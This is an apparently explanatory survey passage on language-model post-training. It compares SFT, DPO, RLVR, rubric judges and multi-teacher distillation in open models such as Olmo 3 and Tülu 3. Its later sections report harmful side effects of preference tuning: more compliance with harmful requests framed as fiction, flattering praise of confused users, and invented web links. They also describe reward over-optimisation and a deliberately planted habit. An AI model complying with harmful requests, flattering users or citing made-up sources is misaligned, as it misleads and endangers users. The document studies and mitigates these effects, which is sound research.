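| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
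| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

The average covers 12 tests for the two smaller models and 10 for the largest. DPO raised it by 4.1 and 3.6 points for the smaller models and 2.1 for the largest, but without AlpacaEval, which tests chat, the gains shrink to about 2.6, 1.8 and 0.3 points. AlpacaEval's GPT judge may also have given higher scores to a model trained on GPT-4o's labels. DPO lowered the largest model's MATH score by 3.5 points.

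The smallest model's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training teaches only style. DPO raised its scores by 10.5 points on MATH, 8.1 on GSM8K and 8.3 on IFEval, where programs check the answers. The base model may already have had the ability, as Zhou and colleagues would argue, but if so, SFT on about 940,000 prompts had not brought it out.

RLVR was a short final stage in Tülu 3 and changed average scores by at most 1.1 points. It helped most clearly in the largest model, where it reversed the fall in the MATH score and raised it to 67.3.

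### Olmo 3 after each stage

A year later, Ai2 gave Olmo 3 a much longer final stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the scores Ettinger and colleagues report for the two 32-billion-parameter models. The last column shows Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 made by extending the Think model's reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300. PopQA tests recall of little-known facts.

| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
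|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
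| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised 18 of the Instruct model's 20 reported scores. The exceptions were IFEval, which barely changed, and safety, which fell by 3.2 points. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, however, safety rose from 89.5 to 89.9.

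The Think model gained less, partly because it started from a much higher level. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million examples, many with long reasoning by strong models such as DeepSeek-R1. DPO still added 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, but it lowered the scores for following exact instructions. The size of the drop on IFEval is uncertain because Ettinger and colleagues report scores that put it at 3.3 points in one place and 1.4 points (from 83.7 to 82.3) in another. The training data may explain the drop, since Ai2 kept only SFT answers that met the constraints in instruction-following prompts but did not apply that check to the chosen answers for DPO.

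Reinforcement learning enlarged the gains in mathematics and logic. It added 34.6 points to the Instruct model's AIME 2025 score, more than twice the 15.1 that DPO added. It also turned the Think model's losses on IFEval and IFBench into large gains, after the model was trained on constraints like those in IFEval and on a separate training set made for IFBench.

But both models' chat scores on AlpacaEval fell. The Instruct model lost 9.9 of the 27.5 points that DPO had added, and the Think model lost its entire gain by the end of the longer run. PopQA scores also fell, and the Think model's dropped below its level after SFT.

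Ai2 trained several DPO versions of each model, with different learning rates and amounts of data, and chose among them partly by their scores on these same tests. The DPO scores are therefore probably a little too high.

### Why RLVR does better after DPO

Comparing scores after each stage can overstate DPO's contribution, because RLVR would have made some of the same improvements without it. To test this, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RLVR separately on the SFT and DPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

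| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so RLVR did not make DPO redundant. RLVR added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 directly after SFT, which doesn't support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that RLVR brings greater improvements after DPO. The model trained with DPO finished higher because it was already 2.6 points ahead before RLVR.

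These were single runs, and a third of the final 2.2-point gap comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in Ai2's set. But the model that started from DPO also led on seven of the other nine tests and was nearly tied on the remaining two.

The benefit of DPO depended on what RLVR could improve. AlpacaEval scores did not improve during RLVR, so the DPO model kept its lead. On OMEGA, a mathematics test whose training problems were in the RLVR data, both models finished with about the same score. On AIME 2025, the model that started from SFT nearly caught up.

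RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so a useful measure of a starting model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The DPO model had a higher pass@k on AIME than the SFT model, even with 32 attempts per problem, although its answers were less varied, which could have lowered its score. DPO had therefore done more than make the model repeat answers that the SFT model could already find in a few tries.

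A longer run might have narrowed the gap, since the 32-billion-parameter Think model was still improving after 2,300 steps. But RLVR takes a lot of compute. The 7-billion-parameter Think model's run took about 15 days, or 6 with later software. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the team kept DPO because it needed little compute, was stable and was easy to adjust.

### Is the gain just distillation?

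Distillation means training one model to reproduce what another can do. Lambert writes that the Olmo 3 recipes are "distilled from a variety of leading, open and closed, language models". Qwen3 32B, which generated many of the chosen answers, was far stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. DPO may simply have transferred some of Qwen's skill to them. If so, developers who already have the strongest model could not expect similar gains.

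The main evidence against this is the experiment, described earlier, in which further SFT on Qwen's answers made an early Think model worse and DPO made it better. SFT lowered its scores on all ten tests. On LiveCodeBench, the model initially scored 67.0, then 55.1 after the further SFT or 72.6 after DPO instead. Copying Qwen's answers therefore can't explain the improvement.

But this doesn't rule out a subtler form of distillation, because the difference between a 32-billion-parameter model's answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer still contains information about what the larger model does well. The result also comes from a model that had already been trained on a great deal of good reasoning, and a model with less SFT might have benefited from copying Qwen.

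The Instruct model allows another check because Qwen3 32B wrote its answers for these pairs without a separate reasoning trace, and Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B the same way.

| Benchmark | Olmo 32B Instruct, SFT | Olmo 32B Instruct, DPO | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| OMEGA | 15.5 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
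| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 28.4 |

On the first three tests, Olmo started well below Qwen and finished about two points above it, which is about what we would expect from distillation. On the last two, it finished far ahead. Olmo is unlikely to have learned to solve logic puzzles from Qwen, which lacked that skill. The gain possibly came from the SFT version of the Think model, which Ai2 had used as the base for the Instruct model and which could already reason at length. Training on pairs that favoured fuller answers may have restored some of that ability. The dataset also included pairs judged by GPT-4.1, with chosen answers from other models.

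A cleaner test of preference tuning takes the chosen answers from a model no better than the student. When Geng and colleagues ran such a test with two Llama models, the gain was tiny. Their larger gains came from using a Qwen model that was better than the student at mathematics. Preference tuning can probably help without a stronger teacher, but the large gains in the Olmo 3 results don't show how much it helps in that case.

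### What recent open models use

Many fully open models still have a separate stage of preference tuning. Hugging Face used no reinforcement learning on SmolLM3 after SFT and preference tuning, and Lambert says Ai2 settled on a very similar way of making preference pairs for Olmo 3. Developers of the largest open-weight models have mostly moved preferences into reinforcement learning, as *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe. Nvidia has used RLHF in two ways within a year. It was the last stage of training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), while in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) a model trained with RLHF was one of several teachers for the final Super model.

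| Model | Source of the preference | Method | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Larger model's answer preferred to a smaller one's | APO, a variant of DPO | After SFT |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | The model's own grades against written criteria | Reinforcement learning | Together with automatic checks |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Model size; GPT-4.1 as well for Instruct | DPO | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |
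| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Reward model | RLHF | Last, after SFT and reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Language model's grades against written criteria | Reinforcement learning | Before distillation |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Fixed pairs, then a judge's choices | Offline DPO, then online DPO | After SFT |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The model's own grades against written criteria | Reinforcement learning | Before distillation |
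| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | Teacher trained with RLHF | Distillation | After reinforcement learning |
| Marin Snowball (2026) | Preferred next token | Final-token preference optimization | Among SFT, RLVR and merging steps |
| Beam (2026) | Not specified in launch coverage | Not specified | Not specified |

Amazon's Rufus-Air, with RLHF at the end, follows the same order as Nemotron 3 Nano.

Feuer describes Snowball's history as a family tree of 14 post-trained models with 15 connections. Some connections are training steps, and others merge the weights of different models. The preference method applies to the last token of a partial answer, so it can correct a particular word choice without comparing whole answers.

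The American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, in October 2026. In *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, Deutscher (2026) describes recipes for adapting the model and says that recipes for self-distillation will follow. These recipes are for changing the finished model, so they don't reveal how Reflection trained it.

Open recipes therefore still use preferences, but many large developers have dropped the separate stage of training on a fixed set of preference pairs.

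### Judges and rubrics inside reinforcement learning

The simplest replacement for preference pairs is to have a language model score answers during reinforcement learning, as Ai2 did in the final stage of training Olmo 3. For general chat prompts, Qwen3 32B scored the policy's answer from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. These prompts made up about 20% of the data for Think and 29% for Instruct. Ai2 calls the stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but no program could verify the reward for these chat prompts.

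The judge seems to have limited the damage from other rewards. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only to follow exact instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. With the full mixture, IFEval improved about as much and AlpacaEval stayed high, which they credit to the judge. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter models ended with lower AlpacaEval scores than they had after DPO.

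A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge. For the explanation of the moon landing, the judge might award five points for getting the facts right, three for using words that a six-year-old knows, and two for saying that the astronauts came home. An answer that is accurate and mentions the return but uses difficult words would earn seven points out of ten, or a reward of 0.7. GRPO then uses these grades in place of a reward model's scores.

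A conventional reward model gives a single number without reasons, and its developers can't easily change what it rewards. Rubrics state the criteria explicitly, let developers adapt them to each prompt, and require less preference data. But a person or model still has to decide what belongs in the rubric and how much each item counts. If the rubric leaves out something users care about, the policy gets no reward for it.

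*DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping conventional reward models. For tasks that programs can't check, the policy acts as the judge, following a rubric. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so the model learns to write and evaluate at the same time. DeepSeek says this gives better results with only a small, varied set of human labels, but the description of the method includes no scores to support the claim. One risk of using the same model for both jobs is that it may miss the same kinds of mistakes when grading as it does when writing.

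*CriPO* (2026) tested rubrics on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using training data that included medical and scientific questions. GRPO with rubric scores raised the average score by roughly 4 to 5 points, while SFT on answers written with the help of the rubrics scored below the starting model on most tests. As with Olmo 3 Think, good answers were more useful as a standard for judging the model's own attempts than as text to copy. The CriPO method, which adds self-distillation to rubric rewards, beat the best alternative by just over a point at both sizes. These results support training on rubric scores, but they don't show whether preference pairs would have done better or worse for the same effort.

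### Distillation from several specialists

Other developers merge several specialist teachers into one student, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash. For DeepSeek-V4, each specialist went through SFT and then GRPO in its own field. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this loss for the student:

Distillation loss = Σ w_i × KL(π ‖ π_i)

Here π is the student, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is its weight. As in RLHF, the KL divergence is averaged over answers generated by the model being trained. The student therefore learns what the specialist would have written next after the student's own partial answers, including those with mistakes. The KL term here pulls the student towards a better model, whereas in RLHF it keeps the policy near the model it started from.

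Suppose the student is partway through a sentence about the moon landing and gives "rocket" a 20% probability of being the next word. If the specialist gives it 40%, the log-ratio is log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the specialist gives it only 5%, the log-ratio is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. The student gets a signal like this for every token, whereas a reward model would have given one score for the whole answer.

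Many developers compute this ratio only for the token that the student chose, because that takes less memory. DeepSeek found that the resulting updates were noisy and often made training unstable, so at each position it compares the two models' probabilities for all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

DeepSeek used distillation to replace the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot AI similarly trained Kimi K2 in a single joint stage, but trained separate specialists and merged them for *Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes preparing a student with SFT and RLVR, training specialist teachers, and then distilling them into the student in repeated rounds.

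According to DeepSeek, distillation avoids the losses that often come from mixing rewards or merging weights directly. Ai2's evidence on mixed rewards is less clear. When Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning straight to Olmo 3's base model, training on several subjects together improved the model less in each subject than training on that subject alone. In later experiments with models that had been through SFT, mixed training again earned lower rewards during training, but the test scores were as good or better. The researchers suggest that the variety kept the model from exploiting any one reward. A developer with Olmo 3's budget may therefore gain little from training many specialists.

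In the Nemotron 3.5 Super recipe, distillation only partly carries preferences into the final model, since Nvidia uses the alignment teacher for only some prompts. In the first round, that teacher handled 20% of the prompts, and teachers for agent tasks, reasoning and visual tool use handled another 75%. For the last 5%, the teacher was the student's own starting version, which helps preserve what the student could already do. In the second round, the alignment teacher's share rose to 30%.

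Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined, while others were still rising. In the second round, it therefore gave the student a target closer to the student's own predictions, a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities (20%) and those of a frozen copy of the student (80%). If the teacher gives a word a probability of 40% and the frozen student gives it 20%, the target is 24%.

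Smaller steps may make training steadier, but the student can still lose some of its teachers' strengths. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, got worse at creative writing, which is judged mostly by preference.

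## What unwanted behaviour can preference tuning cause?

Preference pairs, reward models and rubrics only approximate what users want, so a model can score better on them while becoming worse for users. In open models, preference tuning has increased compliance with harmful requests, flattery of confused users and the number of invented web links. Some of these changes come from training too long on an imperfect measure, and others from unintended patterns in the preference pairs.

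### When more training makes a model worse

Over-optimisation happens when the measured reward keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure peaks and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established this pattern in an experiment that used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because tracking true quality with humans would have needed too many labels. The researchers trained a second reward model (the proxy) on preference pairs labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy against the proxy. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

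For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

Gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and the score starts at zero. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. This β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, or when the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value there.

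Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score is 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4, peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20, falls to 1.40 at 60, and reaches zero at 148. Most of the improvement comes early, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping before it.

The same problem appeared in best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates n answers and the proxy picks one. When n is large enough, the proxy often picks an answer that it overrates. The gold model is also only a model, so the experiment shows the shape of the decline but not how much of the lost quality people would notice.

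DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. It measured true quality as the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The 2022 formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the formula. Correcting the loss for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their reference, relied more on simple cues such as length.

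*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent, and notes that that experiment produced no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Results from Olmo 3 suggest one reason such a law would be hard to find. Ettinger and colleagues found that the best number of preference pairs differed from test to test, so no single stopping point suited every use.

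### Predicting side effects from the data

Developers usually discover side effects by training a model and testing it. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried to find them in the preference data beforehand. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how they did this with Dolci, the 260,000 pairs behind Olmo 3 Instruct. The main version of the method has five steps:

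1. Start with the SFT model, here Llama 3.1 8B after training on Olmo 3's SFT data. Train a sparse autoencoder on its internal states. This is a small network that breaks each state into *features*, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal or bold type.
2. Run both answers in every pair through the model and record which features respond. Group features that tend to respond together into concepts.
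3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts found in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen.
4. Within each group, score a feature +1 for a pair if it responds only to the chosen answer, −1 if only to the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the concept's features and the group's pairs, then subtract the average for the rest of the dataset.
5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep the results that point the same way in both.

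Suppose a group contains 100 pairs about dangerous requests. A refusal feature responds only to the rejected answer in 60 of them and only to the chosen answer in 10, which gives an average of −0.5. If the average elsewhere is +0.1, the difference is −0.6, and the method predicts that training will make refusals rarer for such requests. Subtracting the average elsewhere is necessary because chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of all kinds. The third step does not use the labels because sorting pairs by which answer won would build the result into the groups.

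A second version first finds prompts that share a concept, then compares their chosen and rejected answers. This can reveal a pattern confined to one subject.

The researchers then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (an R² of 0.9), and the second version's for 58%. Many prompt groups each contained only about 260 pairs, or 0.1% of the data, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The test used prompts from Dolci, and it used the same features to make the predictions and measure the results. The R² of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict answers to unfamiliar requests.

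In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used the DPO data alone to predict how the values expressed by Olmo 3 7B Instruct would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

### More help with harmful requests

One prediction was that DPO on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because in some pairs the chosen answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. These requests were often framed as stories or hypothetical cases, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain account of the same research. After DPO, the model more often accepted requests framed this way.

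To find the pairs responsible, Bhalla and colleagues took the difference between the SFT model's average internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. This gave them a direction associated with refusal, and they scored every answer by how far it pointed that way. They could then rank the pairs by how much more the rejected answer resembled a refusal than the chosen one did.

The simplest fix was to delete the top 5% of this ranking, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci. Another, called reward shaping, kept every pair but changed the DPO loss:

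Shaped loss = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r) + λ(s_c − s_r))

Here s_c and s_r are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is negative. Suppose λ is −2, the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Then s_c − s_r is −1 and the added term is +2, so the loss treats the pair as if the model had already mostly learned it. At the start of training, this pair pushes the model about a quarter as hard as usual. If the chosen answer is the refusal instead, the term is −2 and the push is 1.8 times as strong as usual. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen the pairs that favour refusal as well as weaken those that favour compliance, whereas deleting pairs can only remove their effect.

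The researchers tried both fixes on four models, using Tülu 3's preference data for the largest. Each cell below gives three percentages: how often the model gave harmful answers, what share of harmless requests it answered, and its average score on 17 tests of general ability.

| Model | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs deleted | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 / 40.4 | 21.7 / 98.8 / 43.4 | 15.6 / 96.0 / 42.9 | 4.0 / 84.4 / 42.5 |
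| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 / 54.1 | 13.2 / 98.0 / 62.9 | 5.8 / 93.2 / 63.3 | 1.4 / 80.4 / 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 / 58.8 | 14.3 / 100 / 69.8 | 5.1 / 97.6 / 68.8 | 3.4 / 96.4 / 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 / 50.7 | 19.7 / 97.6 / 62.3 | 5.0 / 94.0 / 62.2 | 0.3 / 85.6 / 63.1 |

Ordinary DPO increased harmful answers in all four models, though by only 1.2 points in Olmo 3 7B. In Ai2's own tests, that model's safety rose slightly after DPO, so the direction of the change may depend on the choice of tests. DPO also made every model answer more harmless requests, so part of what looks like weaker safety is a welcome drop in excessive caution.

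Both fixes kept nearly all of DPO's gain in general ability, except in Llama, where the gain was small and reward shaping lost almost a third of it. Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping because it reduced harmful answers the most, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had before DPO. Deleting pairs reduced harmful answers to the SFT level or below, and every model still answered more harmless requests than it had after SFT. That looks like the better choice for a general assistant. The figures for both fixes probably overstate the benefit slightly, since the researchers tried several settings on the smaller models and reported the best.

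Another method tested was activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal state during training. Steering towards refusal while training on the chosen answers worked poorly and left the refusal direction less effective afterwards. It worked better to steer while training on the rejected answers, so that the added direction accounted for the unwanted behaviour and the model had less reason to learn it. In Tülu 3 70B, the first approach left harmful answers at 17.9% and the second cut them to 8.8%.

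Other datasets besides Dolci and the Tülu 3 data also have this problem. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a similar change in the older OLMo 2 7B. The SFT version refused harmful requests that came with formatting instructions, but the DPO version complied. This may be because preference data reward following such instructions, and the habit carries over to requests that the model should refuse. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the safety-related values Olmo 3 7B expressed grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

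Ai2 published its own account of Goodfire's findings in September 2026. According to that account, the identified pairs explain part of the increase in harmful compliance, so other causes may also contribute.

### A change nobody had thought to test for

The prompt-based version of the method also found a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers described the scene in vivid detail, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. Any careful developer would test for harmful answers, but no standard benchmark covers this behaviour. Some earlier methods could predict unintended behaviour from data, but the forum post *where do llm values come from* notes that one of them required researchers to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

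Goodfire says the model responded enthusiastically to such requests after DPO, but the measured change was more modest. On 100 test prompts, a 1-to-7 score for typical elements of the genre rose from 3.26 after SFT to 3.87 after DPO. The score was 3.91 with the whole cluster deleted (0.3% of the pairs) and 3.83 with pairs deleted by keyword. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger cluster of the same stories in the SFT data. The model probably learned the genre there, and DPO on other kinds of fiction may have been enough to strengthen it.

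The same search found other narrow changes in Llama 3.1 8B, each tested on 100 prompts:

| Behaviour | After SFT | After DPO | Best result of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web links that did not work, in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in answers about physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Benchmarks correctly named from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

The links show how preference labels can train a model to write answers that only look good. An answer that points to an official source seems more helpful, and a judge who doesn't click on the link can't tell whether the page exists. The most effective fix was to delete 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, but this reversed only about 15% of the increase. None of the other fixes, including those for fan fiction, had a statistically significant effect.

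Finding the data behind a behaviour is therefore easier than removing the behaviour. Another forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, bases the claim in its title on retraining an OLMo model without the SFT examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour.

### Flattery, formatting and vagueness

DPO made little difference to the model's general sycophancy across 15 tests, although Goodfire's researchers had expected an increase because judges often favour agreeable answers. The model was already highly sycophantic after SFT, so in this recipe most of its general sycophancy came from the example answers used in SFT. Reward shaping had few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data to act on, and it could only bring sycophancy back to its level after SFT. Stronger settings began to lower the model's general ability.

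Physics was an exception. When users wrote confused or pseudo-profound messages about the subject, the chosen answers in Dolci often opened with praise. One user complained that nobody would explain what a photon is. The chosen answer called the frustration justified and the concern profound, while the rejected answer went straight to a definition. A judge could reasonably have preferred the chosen answer for its explanation, but training on the pair also rewards the praise. Reward shaping reversed a little under half of the increase in praise. A test that averages over many subjects would not show the increase.

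The researchers studied formatting, which a program can count. They measured how often answers contained bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, all of which DPO had made more common, and tried to suppress one at a time. Reward shaping and token filtering both brought the styles back towards their SFT levels with little effect on general ability. Token filtering leaves the unwanted words or symbols out of the loss and trains on the rest of the answer. But suppressing one style, such as bold type, usually suppressed the other four as well, apparently because the model represents them as parts of one general style. Fixes based on sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but removed less.

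The researchers planted some habits deliberately to test whether the fixes could remove a habit whose source they knew. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answers kept mentioning goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in roughly half of its answers to unrelated test questions. They also planted vaguer habits, such as a reluctance to take a position on disputed questions. Token filtering worked for goblins, which appear as particular words, but less well for habits spread over a whole answer. Reward shaping and steering were more reliable for those habits.

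Inoculation prompting also helped with the planted habits. During training, the developer adds an instruction to the prompt that asks for the unwanted habit, such as frequent emojis, then leaves the instruction out after training. Because the prompt asks for the emojis in the chosen answer, the model is less likely to learn to use them everywhere. The technique gave no consistent benefit against harmful compliance, and the researchers dropped it from those experiments.

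### Do answers become less varied?

Preference tuning could make a model repeat its own answers more often, or lead different models to converge on the same answer.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) measured how often models pick each option when asked to choose something, such as a sauce or a brand. Olmo 3 7B chose pesto 5% of the time as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. In all three training pipelines tested, DPO moved the model's choices closer to those of a panel of other models.

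These figures are better evidence of convergence between models than of repetition within one. The base model was just as predictable as the final one, but its usual answer was a different sauce. The percentages imply that two separate answers from the base model would match at least 52% of the time, and two from the DPO model at most 53%. The SFT model may have been more varied than either.

The pairs contain hardly any direct examples of such choices. The researchers searched 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs for requests for advice about any of 26 kinds of product. The chosen answer named the favoured brand three times, and the rejected answer named it once. Yet DPO moved Tülu 3's brand choices 8 points closer to those of GPT-4o, which had labelled its data (90% interval, 2 to 14 points). The estimate is rough because the researchers had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled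 the data, but it suggests that a judge's preferences can pass to a model through pairs about other subjects. If many developers use the same few judges, their models may share preferences that none of the developers chose.

In mathematics, variety matters because a model that tries different approaches is more likely to find one that works. Pass@k can reveal a loss of variety that the ordinary score does not show. Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 10% of the time. With 32 attempts at each, it solves about 97% of them at least once. If training makes it solve half the problems 50% of the time and the rest never, its ordinary score rises from 10% to 25%, but its pass@32 falls to 50%.

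Olmo 3 Think showed no such loss on AIME. Its pass rate rose after DPO even with 32 attempts per problem, although its answers had become less varied. Much of the lost variety may have been in wrong solutions. The result doesn't carry over to stories, opinions or recommendations, where there is no correct answer and the loss of variety is itself the harm.

### Changing character or values on purpose

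The methods that cause these accidents can also give a model a chosen personality. For *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers chose 11 personas and wrote a "constitution" describing each one by hand, rather than taking the traits from a survey of users. They generated preference pairs to match and trained on them with DPO, then used SFT on synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They applied the method to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

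Bhalla and colleagues made a model more playful by reversing reward shaping so that it rewarded playfulness. A language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much more playful the answers were than those of the ordinary DPO model. The rating rose steadily with the strength of the added term. General ability fell roughly in proportion, only slightly for a mild change in personality but noticeably for a strong one.

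Researchers can track a model's values through training in a similar way. *Value Drifts* (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models open-ended questions on contested subjects at many points during SFT and preference tuning. A language model classified the stance of each answer, and the researchers recorded how far the stances moved and when. In one example, a base model's answer about immigration was neutral and the finished model's was supportive. Testing only the finished model would not show which stage caused the change.

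Developers can change a model's expressed values without preference tuning, as the American company Nous Research did with Arete-27B, released in November 2026. In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), the company says it wanted to reinforce Western values in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which it had seen dodge politically sensitive questions or answer them in the Chinese government's terms. Razzaq reports in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (2026) that the company used only SFT. The example answers came from Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines. The published data contain an answer from Inkling and one from Qwen for each of 34,878 prompts, so another developer could turn them into preference pairs and compare preference tuning with SFT.

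Nous Research tested the result with 803 prompts on seven subjects, including democracy, surveillance and freedom of expression. Grok 4.7 judged whether each answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own, and had to quote the phrase that did so. The number of such answers fell from about 177 (22%) to 7 (0.9%). On freedom of expression, the share fell from 60% to 1%. A separate score for stating the required facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, still well below Inkling's 3.96. Scores on the two general-ability benchmarks that Razzaq cites hardly changed.

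The company chose the values, the subjects and the source articles, and published the test so others could repeat it. The test is good evidence that one kind of official framing became rare. It doesn't measure whether the model now favours another government's account, or whether it reflects values that people in Western countries share. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), all the training and test prompts were in English, so the results don't show how the model answers the same questions in Chinese.

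## What do published accounts leave out?

In November 2023, a few weeks after Zephyr-Beta came out, its developers at Hugging Face published the code behind it. In *The Alignment Handbook* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues wrote that there were few public resources on how to train a model on preferences, what data to collect, and which metrics to follow, and they set out to fill these gaps.

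Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* contained scripts for training and testing chat models, with a recipe file listing all the settings for each run. It covered SFT, reward models, DPO and rejection sampling, in which a developer generates several answers to each prompt and trains on the best. Its page also has Zephyr models from before and after DPO, in full and low-memory versions, so developers can compare their own runs with the originals.

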